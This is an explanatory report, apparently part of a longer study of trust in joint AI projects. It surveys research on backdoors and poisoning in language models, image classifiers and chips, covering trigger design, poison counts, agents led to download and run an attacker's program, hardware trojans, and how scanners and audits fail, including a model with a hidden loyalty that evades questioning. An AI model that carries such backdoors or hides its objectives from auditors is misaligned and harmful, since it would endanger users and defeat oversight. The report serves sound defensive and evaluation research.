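*Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (Kalavasis, Sotiraki and colleagues, 2024) describes a backdoor that does not need a random first layer. The paper assumes instead that the developer obfuscates every model before release, rewriting it so that it gives practically the same answers but nobody can understand how it works. A company might do this to protect trade secrets. The developer converts the trained network into a circuit of simple logical operations, obfuscates the circuit, and converts it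 back into a network. An attacker adds the backdoor just before the obfuscation.

The attacker picks a secret string of, say, 128 bits and uses a standard cryptographic function to stretch it into 256 bits. The circuit stores only the long string. The backdoor activates when an input contains a short string that the function stretches into the stored one.

The proof that an inspector cannot detect this starts by replacing the stored string with 256 truly random bits. Only 2¹²⁸ short strings exist, compared with 2²⁵⁶ long ones, so almost certainly no short string stretches into the replacement. The backdoor can then never open, and the circuit gives the same answers as a clean one on every input. Indistinguishability obfuscation, the type that Kalavasis and colleagues use, guarantees that nobody can efficiently tell apart the obfuscated versions of two equally large circuits that always give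 the same answers. Nobody can efficiently tell the stretched string from random bits either. An inspector who could tell the backdoored model from a clean one would therefore have to break one of these two guarantees.

Kalavasis and colleagues add a signature check to prevent copying. Their version for language models also assumes that the attacker can conceal a message in ordinary writing, for example through a pattern of typing errors, because text has no insignificant final digits in which to hide a trigger. They leave open how to prevent copying in language models.

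They describe their constructions as purely theoretical, and Bogdanov and colleagues consider this form of obfuscation far from practical. The proof also compares the backdoored model with an honest model that is obfuscated too. If partners agree to exchange only readable models, an obfuscated one would be suspicious in itself.

Someone who can read a model's weights may also be able to detect a backdoor without being able to find its trigger. In 2024, Draguns and colleagues put backdoors in language models by writing cryptographic functions directly into the weights. According to *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026), no efficient method can produce the triggers, even with white-box access, but the backdoors are not fully undetectable. Bogdanov and colleagues mention newer constructions for already trained image classifiers. These constructions rely on different assumptions or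 on experiments. None of this work settles whether a language model trained in the usual way can carry a backdoor that white-box inspection provably cannot detect.

### Removing a backdoor without detecting it

Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) prove in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* that a defender can sometimes remove a backdoor that is impossible to detect. They compare the method to washing hands, which removes germs even if no one can see them.

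The paper illustrates the idea with a program that does addition but gives wrong answers to a random 15 per cent of questions. Suppose the program is wrong about 27 + 58. The user picks a random number, such as 40, and asks the program for 27 + 40 and 58 − 40, then for the sum of the two answers, 67 + 18. Each of the three steps fails at most 15 per cent of the time, so the final answer is wrong at most 45 per cent of the time. Repeating this with new random numbers and taking the most common answer makes an error very unlikely, and the user never has to find out which questions the program gets wrong.

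A similar method works on a model if the correct answers follow a simple enough pattern. Suppose the correct answer is always twice the input plus one, but a backdoor makes the model answer 90 instead of 21 when the input is 10. The defender can ask about 3 and 6, which return 7 and 13. A straight line through these two points gives the correct answer of 21 for an input of 10. With more complicated inputs, the defender estimates the answer from random points on a line through the suspicious input, repeats this, and takes the median estimate. Each point looks like an ordinary input, so an attacker could corrupt enough answers to make the median wrong only by making the model inaccurate in general, which the defender can test.

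This method needs only black-box access, but small errors grow when the defender extends the line. In the basic version, they can grow in proportion to the number of values in the input. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues also describe a way to produce a whole clean model instead of correcting one answer at a time. It works for another family of patterns, including shallow decision trees.

All these methods require the correct answers to follow a certain pattern, such as a linear function, and to be outside the attacker's control. This might be true for a model that estimates a physical quantity, but there is no known reason to think that a chatbot's correct replies follow any of the patterns in the proofs. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues call their results preliminary evidence that such techniques could eventually work on real systems.

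The 2022 paper proposed averaging a model's answers over many slightly altered copies of an input. This neutralises a backdoor if the alterations are larger than the change that activates it. An attacker who knows the size of the alterations can use a bigger change. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues add that an attacker can also corrupt the answers to all the inputs around a chosen target.

### What a supplier of labelled data can hide

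Data poisoning gives an attacker less control than editing a model directly. In the October preprint *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, Kaneko (2026) asks whether a poisoner can still install a trigger rule that nobody else can work out. The proof covers cases in which the rule enters training only through the data's labels, which mark whether the model should show the planted behaviour or respond normally.

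Suppose an attacker trains a model on 5,000 labelled examples, and the model then shows the planted behaviour on most new triggers and hardly ever on other inputs. Anyone can then test whether an input is a trigger by entering it into the model and watching the response. The model has therefore learned the rule for recognising triggers from those 5,000 examples. A defender with 5,000 labelled examples of the same kind can run the same training and get an equally good model.

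Conversely, if no efficient method can learn a rule from examples, training on labels cannot install it. An attacker therefore cannot use labels to install a rule that nobody can reconstruct. Keeping part of the rule secret does not help, because the secret can reach the weights only through the labels.

Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters: Qwen2.5, Llama 3, Mistral and Gemma 2. The inputs were lists of 16 numbers from 0 to 1,023. Under an easy rule, a list was a trigger if the number in one secret position was at least 512. Under a hard rule, a list was a trigger if the sum of its numbers, each multiplied by a secret weight, left a remainder of at least 512 when divided by 1,024. The attacker trained each model to produce a fixed phrase in response to triggers. The defender trained another copy of the original model, with the same number of labelled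 examples, to say whether a list was a trigger. Kaneko repeated the test with three earlier poisoning attacks on ordinary text.

The table shows the results when the attacker used 10,000 triggers. Accuracy weights triggers and other inputs equally, so guessing scores 50 per cent. The results for number lists are ranges across the four models, and the others are averages.

| Trigger rule | Attacker's accuracy | Defender's accuracy |
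|---|---|---|
| Number in one secret position | 86–94% | 85–93% |
| Secret weighted sum | 50–51% | 48–51% |
| Sentence structure | 86% | 84% |
| Writing style | 79% | 80% |
| Pattern of word choices | 90% | 88% |

Under the hard rule, the attacker's models scored 82 to 87 per cent on their training examples but did no better than guessing on new ones, so they had memorised examples without learning the rule. These results are consistent with the proof, although lists of 16 numbers are much smaller than the problems that real encryption relies on. The usual way of training language models failed to learn the hard rule, but a different method might still learn it.

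The proof's main limit for an inspector is that the defender must already have labelled examples of triggers, which white-box access does not supply. If the trigger is a fixed secret phrase, almost all the difficulty is in obtaining an example, since one example may reveal the phrase.

Kaneko tested one way of getting examples, using rules that required particular strings to appear together. An existing search tool proposed likely triggers, and the backdoored model's responses supplied the labels. With one or two strings, the defender needed no more examples than with perfect labels. With three to eight, it needed about three times as many, and with ten, most attempts failed even with 10,000 examples. The test also gave the search tool the planted response to look for, which a real inspector may not know.

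The proof does not cover backdoors that enter through the random numbers used in training, direct changes to the weights, training inputs crafted with a secret key, or an outside service that the model consults, so it is compatible with the 2022 and 2024 results. It also addresses only reconstruction. A defender who has learned the rule can block triggers before they reach the model, but the backdoor remains in the weights, and the defender must already suspect a backdoor to start looking.

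### How partners divide the work

A partner who only supplies labelled data is less able to hide a backdoor than one who controls the training randomness or edits the weights. The table shows what the proofs imply for each of these roles, depending on what the other side can inspect.

| What the partner controls | What it could hide | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Labels of the training data | The trigger rule, until the other side has enough labelled triggers | Detection may still be difficult |
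| Random numbers used in training | The existence of a backdoor, even from white-box inspection | Proved only for some networks, mainly with random, untrained layers |
| A finished model that others can only query | The existence of a backdoor and its triggers | White-box inspection may reveal the added component |
| A finished model in obfuscated form | The existence of a backdoor, even from white-box inspection | The obfuscation is far from practical |

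The institute that trains on a partner's data also has the advantage of knowing the training procedure, which it would need to repeat the attacker's work, and of having the poisoned examples in its own files. It does not know which examples are poisoned, but if someone later discovers a trigger, it can search the stored data for similar triggers.

A partner who writes the inputs as well as the labels could craft the inputs with a secret key, and Kaneko's proof would not cover that attack. Kaneko knows of no poisoning attack that has gained cryptographic protection this way.

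With finished models, a developer that withholds its weights to protect its secrets also prevents the other side from finding a signature check.

Even a provably undetectable backdoor does not reduce d to zero, because the proofs cover only inspection of the model. Someone may still expose a partner by informing on it, finding records of how it generated its random numbers, or intercepting an altered input when it uses the backdoor.

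## Experiments with poisoned data and tampered models

The proofs about concealment concern the best any attacker or inspector could do, while experiments show what happens with ordinary training methods and existing inspection tools. Researchers plant their own backdoor, count how often it works, and then try to find or remove it.

### How many poisoned documents an attack needs

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 language models from scratch to test whether an attacker must poison a fixed percentage of the pre-training data. Earlier experiments had measured poison as a percentage, which implied that larger models are safer because developers train them on more text and an attacker would have to poison more of it.

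The models had between 600 million and 13 billion parameters (weights). In the main runs, each model trained on about 20 tokens of text per parameter, a common rule for using computing power efficiently. The smallest therefore trained on about 12 billion tokens and the largest on 260 billion. Souly and colleagues scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through this text to make each model produce gibberish after a trigger and write normally otherwise.

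The researchers measured the effect using perplexity, which is higher when text is less predictable. A rise of more than 50 after the trigger meant the writing was noticeably garbled. The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents, but with 250 the rise exceeded 200 at every model size. Those 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, which was 0.0035 per cent of the smallest model's training text and 0.00016 per cent of the largest's.

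At the 0.1 per cent poison rate used in an earlier experiment, an attacker would have to plant 260 million tokens in the largest model's training text, or about 155,000 documents of the same average length. An attacker who needs only 250 documents could write them in an afternoon with a language model. Adding clean text did not weaken the attack in the range that Souly and colleagues tested. They suggest that larger models learn more from each example, which would offset the larger amount of clean data.

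Members of a joint project can therefore underestimate a partner's influence if they look only at the percentage of documents it supplies. A partner that supplies one in every 10,000 documents in a collection of 10 million has supplied 1,000, four times as many as this attack needed.

Souly and colleagues also planted a different behaviour, switching from English to German, in a partly trained model of 6.9 billion parameters. Success again depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model was trained on. Further training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor, but the speed varied with how they had spread the poisoned examples, and they had too few runs to explain why.

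The number of poisoned examples also mattered most in fine-tuning, where a developer adjusts a trained model with a smaller set of examples. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 to refuse harmful requests unless they contained a trigger. Increasing the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference to the attack. They got similar results with GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's public fine-tuning service.

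*The 'Sure' Trap* (Tan, Huang and Li, 2025) reports a threshold of about 50 poisoned examples in fine-tuning sets of 1,000 to 10,000 examples. Above that number, Llama models often answered dangerous requests that contained the trigger. GPT-3.5 mostly stopped before giving any harmful content, so the same poison can affect models differently. None of the poisoned answers contained anything harmful, so a filter that looks for dangerous answers would have little to flag.

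Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues argue in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) that outsiders can feasibly poison pre-training data on a large scale by planting text in public discussion sections on other people's websites. They also built a method for estimating how much planted text survives collection and filtering.

### From poisoned text to a harmful command

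Souly and colleagues did not test whether their pre-training backdoors survive post-training, and they call earlier findings on this inconclusive. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested whether such backdoors survive, using a more dangerous behaviour.

Researchers trained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters from scratch on 100 billion tokens of web text, 0.1 per cent of it poisoned. They then used three rounds of further training, all on clean data, to make each model into an agent, a system that carries out tasks by issuing commands to a computer. The models learned first from examples of good answers, then from comparisons between better and worse answers, and finally from practice on tasks that a program could mark.

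The planted action was a command to download a program from the attacker's server and run it. Hu and colleagues tried two types of trigger. One was ordinary text that could appear in a user's own request, such as a file path containing a certain company's name. The other was a rare string of characters, which an attacker would have to place in something the agent reads, such as a web page.

They generated 32 answers to each test prompt and, for their main measure, counted the attack as successful on a prompt if at least one answer contained the command. They chose this rule because a deployed agent may meet the trigger many times and the attacker needs only one success. They also reported the single-try rate, the share of all answers that contained the command. The table gives both rates after the last round of training, averaged over three training runs that differed only in their random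 numbers.

| Trigger | Model size (parameters) | Single try | At least once in 32 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 0.6 billion | 0.7% | 13.1% |
| Ordinary text | 1.7 billion | 10.9% | 51.9% |
| Ordinary text | 4 billion | 50.9% | 92.7% |
| Rare string | 0.6 billion | 0.1% | 2.1% |
| Rare string | 1.7 billion | 0.4% | 4.0% |
| Rare string | 4 billion | 1.8% | 10.5% |

The rule makes a large difference. A user who gave the 4-billion-parameter agent one task containing the ordinary trigger faced a roughly even chance of an attack, not 92.7 per cent. If the task contained the rare string instead, the chance was less than 1 in 50.

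The two columns also show that some prompts were much more vulnerable than others. If every prompt with the rare string had carried the same 1.8 per cent chance, the probability of at least one success in 32 tries would have been

1 − (1 − 0.018)³² ≈ 0.44

The actual figure was 10.5 per cent, so the successes must have clustered on a minority of prompts. An inspector who tried one triggered prompt hundreds of times could still miss the backdoor, and would do better to try many different prompts.

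Results varied considerably between training runs. For the 4-billion-parameter model with the rare string, results from the three runs ranged from 3.8 to 20.0 per cent over 32 tries and from 0.2 to 4.0 per cent on a single try. With ordinary text, they ranged from 87.9 to 96.7 per cent over 32 tries and from 37.2 to 61.8 per cent on a single try. Hu and colleagues searched the answers for the command but did not run it. According to an AI judge that checked a sample, at least 93 per cent of the commands would have worked.

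Without a trigger, the agents behaved normally. On 300 ordinary requests, no agent produced the command after post-training. When Hu and colleagues removed the rare string from the test prompts, the command appeared in at most 0.06 per cent of answers. Agents trained without poison never produced it. The poisoned models also did about as well as clean ones on general tests. At the largest size, they averaged 58.5 per cent after pre-training, and the clean model averaged 58.3 per cent. A partner that checked only the agent's usefulness would have no reason to suspect tampering.

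Hu and colleagues' poisoning rate of 0.1 per cent amounted to roughly 500,000 documents, so the 92.7 per cent result does not apply to an attack with 250 documents, the number used in the earlier experiment. When they used only 250, the attack success rate after post-training was zero at every model size they tried. With 2,500 documents and the rare string, the largest model produced the command in 0.07 per cent of answers, and at least once in 32 tries on 1.4 per cent of prompts. That result comes from one training run.

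Some of the smaller runs also fit poorly with the idea that the number of poisoned documents alone determines success. With 50,000 poisoned documents and the rare string, a 1.7-billion-parameter model trained on 40 billion tokens reached a success rate of 20.8 per cent over 32 tries. A 4-billion-parameter model trained on 100 billion tokens, with the same number of poisoned documents, reached only 0.8 per cent. Each figure comes from a single run, so chance may explain much of the gap. Still, the evidence that a nearly constant number of poisoned documents is enough is so far stronger for simple behaviours measured soon after poisoning than for actions that must survive long clean training.

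The first round of clean training made the backdoor more visible. For the largest model with the rare string, the backdoor's success rate over 32 tries rose from 0.4 per cent after pre-training to 13.1 per cent after that round, because only then had the model learned the format in which agents receive requests and issue commands. An institute that tests a shared base model before adapting it may therefore test too early.

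### A base model that passes its checks

*BadBone* (Yang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes a backdoor for image classifiers that, unlike Hu and colleagues' backdoor, is designed to activate only after the recipient adapts the model. The attacker supplies a base model, and the recipient adapts it by visual prompt learning, which takes little compute. The recipient leaves the weights unchanged and trains only a border of pixels, which is added to every image so that the model can do a new task, such as reading house numbers. The attacker simulates this adaptation while tampering with the weights. The finished backdoor activates only when an image has both the recipient's border and a trigger.

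In one test, Yang and colleagues put a backdoor in ResNet50, a widely used model, and adapted the model to sort everyday pictures into ten classes. After adaptation, it put 98.66 per cent of images with the trigger into the attacker's chosen class. An adapted clean model put 12.44 per cent there, close to the 10 per cent expected from guessing. Before adaptation, on the original task with 1,000 classes, the backdoored model put 0.10 per cent of triggered images into the attacker's class, the same as a clean model.

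A recipient with a trusted copy of the ResNet50 might notice that the backdoored version scored lower on its original task, at 72.03 per cent compared with 76.15 per cent for the clean version. However, a recipient who compared the two models only on the new task would choose the backdoored one, which scored 91.04 per cent after adaptation, while the clean one scored 51.58 per cent. The backdoored model did better because the attacker had already trained it on similar pictures.

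Yang and colleagues tried six published defences, three of which look for backdoors. Two, Neural Cleanse and ABS, classed all six tested models as clean. The third, MNTD, flagged both versions of one model type as highly suspicious but mostly missed the other four models. The other three defences try to remove backdoors. One left the attack on ResNet50 as strong as before. Another stopped the attack on a smaller model but cut the model's accuracy on the new task from 77.52 to 52.10 per cent. The last damaged the model without removing the backdoor.

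Help Net Security's *This AI model backdoor attack stays hidden until you customize the model* says the scanners failed because the backdoor was inactive during the checks. This can only be part of the explanation, because Yang and colleagues ran the three detection tools on models they had already adapted. So repeating the same scans after adaptation would not have solved the problem, although testing with many kinds of altered images might have.

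The attacker needs to know roughly what the recipient will use the model for. When Yang and colleagues prepared a model with photographs of faces and then adapted it to everyday pictures, the trigger still worked 79.26 per cent of the time, but accuracy fell to 11.50 per cent, which any user would notice. The recipient must also follow the supplier's instructions for matching old classes to new ones. A partner in a joint project is more likely to meet both conditions than a stranger who uploads a model to a public website, because the partner would normally know the task and might well write the instructions. Help Net Security reports no record of the attack in deployed systems.

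Whether a backdoor survives when the recipient changes the model's weights depends on how the attacker built it. *Architectural Backdoors in Neural Networks*, a 2022 paper, describes models trained to recognise German traffic signs and then fine-tuned on Belgian ones. One backdoor disappeared after a single pass through the new data, and another faded slowly. A third, built into the network's structure, survived throughout.

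### Searching the training data

A project that holds its own training data can look for poison before it trains anything. Suppose a collection of 10 million documents contains 250 poisoned ones, and reviewers read 10,000 chosen at random. Each document they pick has a chance of 250 in 10 million, or 0.000025, of being poisoned. The chance that the sample includes at least one is

1 − (1 − 0.000025)¹⁰'⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.22

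The reviewers must also recognise the document. If they would do so half the time, the chance of discovery falls to about 12 per cent. In the earlier deterrence example, a chance above 20 per cent was enough to deter a partner whom the victims were certain to identify. A sample of 10,000 would just reach that level with perfect reviewers, but not with reviewers who recognise the document half the time.

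Reviewers can find poisoned documents much more easily if they know who supplied each document. In the last row of the table, one partner supplied 100,000 documents, including all 250 poisoned ones, and the reviewers sample only that partner's documents.

| Documents sampled from | Poisoned documents | Number read | Chance of including at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 250 | 10,000 | 22% |
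| 10 million | 250 | 120,000 | 95% |
| 100 million | 250 | 10,000 | 2.5% |
| One partner's 100,000 | 250 | 1,000 | 92% |

Reading a tenth as many documents raises the chance of finding a poisoned one from 22 to 92 per cent. This depends on provenance, a checkable record of where a component came from and who changed it. Without such a record, a growing collection helps the attacker, who still needs only 250 documents while reviewers have more to read.

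Automatic filters can check every document, but they also flag clean ones. *TraceGuard* (2026) presents a filter for data that combine images and text. Across 19 poisoned collections, the filter caught 98.4 per cent of the poisoned examples on average and flagged 5.4 per cent of the clean ones. The best of three rival filters caught 46.9 per cent and flagged 23.0 per cent of the clean examples.

If a filter for text worked as well as TraceGuard, it would remove 246 of the 250 poisoned documents in the collection of 10 million, along with about 540,000 clean ones. A developer could probably do without a twentieth of its data. But only about one in 2,200 of the flagged documents would be poisoned, so investigators would struggle to tell from them that an attack had taken place, let alone who was responsible.

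Such a filter would still force the attacker to plant more documents, about 15,600 for 250 to get through. Results from Hu and colleagues suggest that a less thorough filter could also help against some attacks, although they argue that filters need to catch nearly all the poison. In one series of runs with the rare string, cutting the poison by 90 per cent lowered the success rate over 32 tries from 20.0 to 0.8 per cent. They did not run the same series with the ordinary trigger, where the attack was much stronger to begin with.

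Filters can also fail completely when an attack does not look the way their designers expected. *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) considers poison in benchmarks (standard tests for models) and in training data offered as a way to improve benchmark scores. Two common filters discard examples that are hard for a language model to predict. Here the poisoned examples were easier to predict than the clean ones, so the filters caught few of them at a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent. On two of three datasets, one filter scored practically every poisoned example lower than every clean one. Reversing that filter would have caught nearly all of them, but a defender would have had to know beforehand to do so. Partners who write tests together could face this problem if they later train on each other's practice questions.

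Most datasets from partners are presumably clean, so false alarms are especially important. *GradSentry* (2026) tested filters on unpoisoned datasets. Its own method kept most of the data, while CUBE and GraCeFul discarded more on several datasets. If a filter flagged an honest partner's data, that partner might have to defend itself against an accusation of sabotage.

*ProtegoFed* (2026) comes closest to joint development because it studies several parties training one model together on their own data, some of it poisoned. In one difficult test, its filter caught 99.08 per cent of the poison but scored 79.12 per cent on a measure that also counts false alarms, which implies that about a third of the examples it flagged were clean. CUBE, another filter, caught no poison in some of the tests.

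### Inspecting the finished model

A partner may hand over a model without its training data. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) distinguishes two dangers in that case. A model file can contain ordinary malware that runs when someone opens it, which conventional scanners can look for. A backdoor in the weights involves no malicious code, so detecting it requires a different kind of tool.

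*The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) describes a scanner that Microsoft researchers built to detect backdoored models. The scanner relies on the tendency of these models to memorise the examples that poisoned them. It needs white-box access, and it prompts a model to reproduce pieces of its training data, then picks out strings that might be triggers. It then tests whether these strings cause unusual patterns in the model's outputs and internal activity. According to AI News' *Microsoft unveils method detect sleeper agent backdoors*, the inspector does not need to know the planted behaviour, whereas one rival method requires this.

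*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) summarises tests of a backdoor scanner on models with between 270 million and 14 billion parameters. The scanner detected 36 of 41 models with backdoors that produced a fixed output, and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. In a harder test, it reconstructed a working trigger for most of six models that wrote insecure code when triggered.

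Thirteen clean models are too few to establish a low false-alarm rate. Even if the true rate were 20 per cent, a test on 13 clean models would produce no false alarms about one time in 18. Suppose 10 of 1,000 shared models contain backdoors and the scanner finds nine of them. At a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent, it would also flag about 10 clean models, so nearly half of its alarms would be correct. At 20 per cent, it would flag 198 clean models, and fewer than one alarm in 20 would be correct.

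The scanner also works best on fixed triggers and may miss those that depend on context. Hu and colleagues' ordinary trigger worked with file paths that were not in the poisoned data, so it may be harder to find than a single memorised string. Nobody appears to have run the scanner on their models.

Other white-box methods give the inspector a hint about the trigger. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes tests on models that other researchers had backdoored. One model's trigger contained the word "deployment", and the method's top suggestions were phrases about deploying a model, but none of them set off the backdoor. An inspector would know roughly where to look but could not yet demonstrate that anything was wrong.

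Qin, Hua and colleagues assumed that the inspector already knows the harmful action and only has to find the situation that triggers it. Their 2025 method worked on simple backdoors built for the experiment but failed in more realistic settings, even with this advantage.

Recognising a known trigger is much easier than finding an unknown one. In *LLM Forensics* (2026), models of 1 billion and 8 billion parameters switched from English to French or German after certain strings. Internal signals separated prompts with these strings from other prompts almost perfectly, but some of the signals only registered the trigger, and suppressing them would not necessarily have stopped the switch. A partner could use such signals to watch for a known trigger in a deployed system, but they would not have revealed the trigger initially.

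Blind audits test both auditors and their tools by having one team train a model with a hidden objective that other teams then try to discover. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (Lamerton and Roger, 2026) summarises one such audit by Marks and colleagues, in which methods that examined the model's internal activity could recover the objective, but questioning the model never succeeded under realistic conditions. Lamerton and Roger's own black-box audits found little unless the auditors knew whom the model secretly favoured, while screening the training data did better. If a partner permits only queries, auditors are therefore limited to the weakest of these methods.

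### From the laboratory to a real partner

The largest model in Souly and colleagues' main experiment had 13 billion parameters, and Hu and colleagues' largest had 4 billion. The most advanced commercial models are far larger. Hu and colleagues expect these to be at least as vulnerable, because the attack worked better on larger models in their experiment. But they tested only three sizes, which is a weak basis for predicting results at a hundred times the scale. Large developers also often add a stage of training on selected high-quality text between pre-training and post-training. Nobody knows whether this stage would weaken a backdoor of this kind.

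The planted behaviours were also simple, such as repeating one command. Hu and colleagues worry more about a model that puts a different, subtle flaw into every program it writes, especially now that so many programmers use AI agents. They leave open whether poisoned pre-training data could cause this.

The detection results may also be too optimistic because researchers usually test a scanner on backdoors not designed to evade it. A partner that knew which scanner the other side used could run it on its own model first and hand the model over only when the scanner found nothing. The partner would also choose the dataset, the model and the time of delivery, all of which the experimenters fixed in advance.

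In other respects, a real partner has a harder task than the experimenters. The experimenters could put poisoned text straight into the training data without a colleague asking where it came from, and they risked nothing if someone found it. Their success rates apply only after a partner has decided to attack and the poison has reached the model, so an institute cannot use them to estimate how likely its partner is to try.

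The rates also do not account for the controls around an agent in use. Hu and colleagues recommend running agents in isolated environments with few permissions and requiring a person to approve risky commands. These precautions do not depend on finding the trigger, because the agent must issue the harmful command whatever prompted it. The 92.7 per cent figure covers commands that the agent wrote, and they did not measure how many would have got past such controls.

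## Experiments with tampered chips and shared computers

Like the other researchers who planted backdoors in weights or training data, Yang and colleagues ran their models on computers that worked as intended. A partner that supplies or runs the computers can also change a model's answers without altering the stored model.

### From chip design to data centre

A hardware trojan is a malicious circuit added to a chip during design or manufacture. Firmware is the built-in software that starts a device and controls its parts. Administrators can often replace compromised firmware, but they cannot remove a circuit from a finished chip.

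Chip designers license ready-made blocks of circuitry from outside suppliers, and one processor may combine blocks from several. The buyer may never deal directly with some of these suppliers, according to Help Net Security's *A hardware security AI assistant that checks chips for hidden backdoors* (2026). The finished design goes to a chip factory, called a foundry, and the chips then go to companies that build circuit boards and servers.

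| Step | Who does the work | What they could alter |
|---|---|---|
| Design | The chip company and its suppliers of circuit blocks | The circuit's logic |
| Conversion into a layout | Makers and users of chip design software | The layout, or where the chip stores a model's weights |
| Manufacture | The foundry | The physical circuit, after the designer's last check |
| Assembly | Makers of boards and servers | Components on the board |
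| Firmware | Chip, board and server makers, and anyone who can install updates | Start-up and control software, even years later |
| Operation | The data centre's administrators | Settings, firmware and the contents of memory |

Attackers early in this chain can reach more machines but know less about how people will use them. A foundry may not know which chips will go to a research project, so it would have to alter many of them or find out where each one is going. A data-centre administrator can see whose experiment is running on which server.

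### A backdoor split between model and chip

*HAMLOCK* (Amgain, Lobo and colleagues, 2025) splits a backdoor between a model and the chip that runs it. In its scenario, a customer gives an image classifier to a custom-chip manufacturer, for use in a product such as a car. The manufacturer changes the weights of one to three neurons (units in the network) so that they produce unusually high values when an image contains the trigger, a small square. One trojan in the chip detects these values, and another then raises the score of the attacker's chosen class.

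Without the tampered chip, the model still classifies triggered images correctly. The manufacturer can carry out the attack alone because it also loads the model onto the chip.

Amgain and colleagues tested the attack on four image datasets with three types of model. The table gives the range of results for each version.

| | One altered neuron | Three altered neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Attack success rate on ordinary hardware | 0.0–0.6% | 0.0–0.6% |
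| Attack success rate on the tampered chip | 100% | 93.0–100% |
| Accuracy lost on ordinary images | 0.1–2.6 points | 0.0–2.8 points |
| Largest increase in chip area | 0.08% | 0.10% |
| Largest increase in power use | 1.14% | 3.39% |

The largest accuracy losses were on ImageNet, the hardest dataset. A customer that trained the model itself would know its original score and might notice a drop of two or three points, but could attribute it to converting the model for the new chip. The trojans need the same few components on any design, so they increase power use by a larger percentage on a small, low-power chip. On the other two designs, they increased it by at most 0.05 per cent.

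Yang and colleagues also tried two scanners, Neural Cleanse and MNTD, which flagged none of the altered models. Both search the model for signs of a backdoor, but here the model contains only half of one. Two other tools, IBD-PSC and TED, examine individual images and the model's internal activity, and they did about as well as guessing. The same tools caught between 81 and 100 per cent of triggered images when the backdoor was entirely in the weights, which is good evidence that splitting the backdoor caused them to fail.

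Retraining did not remove the backdoor either. The one-neuron version still worked every time, and the three-neuron version worked at least 89.5 per cent of the time. In one test, the defender even retrained the model on images with the exact trigger, but the model already classified those images correctly, so there was no error for the training to correct.

Partners who deliver a model and a chip separately therefore need to test the assembled system, because each part can pass its own tests while the product still contains a backdoor. When Amgain and colleagues ran two black-box tools, STRIP and BBCal, on the model and tampered hardware together, both again did little better than guessing. These tools also missed the ordinary backdoor in nearly every trial, so they may simply be weak tests.

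A project could instead rerun some of the chip's inputs on another manufacturer's hardware and compare the answers, because the two would disagree whenever the trigger appeared. Suppose it rechecks a random 5 per cent of inputs and the attacker uses the trigger 50 times. The chance of rechecking at least one triggered input is

1 − (1 − 0.05)⁵⁰ ≈ 0.92

An attacker who needed to use the trigger only once would escape detection 95 per cent of the time. The comparison would also have to continue after delivery. Amgain and colleagues, who did not try this kind of comparison, describe trojans that stay inactive until the chip has processed a certain number of inputs, which could be long after the acceptance tests.

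Amgain and colleagues tested image classifiers on custom chips and explicitly excluded the general-purpose graphics processors (GPUs) on which most large models run. Swarup Bhunia, one of the researchers, said in Help Net Security's *A hardware neural network backdoor that hides in plain sight* that he expects the method to work on language models running on custom chips, though his team is still working on that. The researchers also acknowledge that such attacks have not been widely observed on AI chips in use.

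### How often inspection finds a planted circuit

The claim that HAMLOCK's trojans are undetectable in hardware is based on argument rather than experiment. Amgain and colleagues used commercial software to design the circuits and estimate their size and power use, but they did not manufacture a chip or run any hardware inspection.

They considered two methods of detecting the trojan. Logic testing feeds a chip many inputs to try to set off the trojan, and they argue that a neural network has far too many possible internal states for this to work. Side-channel analysis looks for unexpected power use or timing, and they argue that normal differences between chips would hide such a small circuit. The second argument seems reasonable for an increase of 0.01 per cent but less certain for one of 3.39 per cent.

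Inspectors can find tampering more easily if they can read the design. University of Florida researchers hid a trojan in a small encryption circuit and then found it with VeriChat, an AI assistant that runs checking tools on design files. One tool counted the circuit's memory elements and found several it should not have needed. Another proved mathematically that the design could leak data it should keep private.

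The trojan activated only after one exact sequence of three bytes. With random input, the chance of that sequence is about 1 in 17 million (2²⁴) per clock cycle. A simulator running 1,000 cycles a second would take nearly five hours on average to produce it, while a finished chip running a billion cycles a second would take about a sixtieth of a second. Testers could set off this trojan quickly on a real chip, though they would still have to notice the leak. Each extra byte in the trigger would make the average wait 256 times longer.

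The Florida team planted the trojan it was looking for, and the simulation that showed the leak used the known trigger. As Help Net Security notes, the demonstration shows only that the process works on a known implant. VeriChat's published accuracy of 87.73 per cent is a reviewer's score for its answers to questions, not the share of trojans it finds. Neither this demonstration nor HAMLOCK gives a detection rate or a cost for inspecting finished chips, so a partner cannot use them to estimate d, the chance of discovery.

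The chance of detecting tampering also depends on how many chips were altered. Looking at a chip's circuits layer by layer destroys it, so a project can inspect only a few. If a foundry altered every chip, inspecting one could be enough. If an attacker altered 10 chips in a cluster of 1,000, destroying 20 chosen at random would give only about an 18 per cent chance of including an altered one, before allowing for inspectors' mistakes.

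### Changing a model in a server's memory

An attacker may be able to alter a model through the servers that run it, without using a trojan. On 29 October 2026, Eclypsium, an American firmware and hardware security company, published a report on this method. CNN's account, carried by Scripps News, describes two examples. In one, the researchers greatly increased the probability that a model assigned to a Chinese invasion of Taiwan. In the other, a model advised a user with chest pain to stay at home instead of going to hospital.

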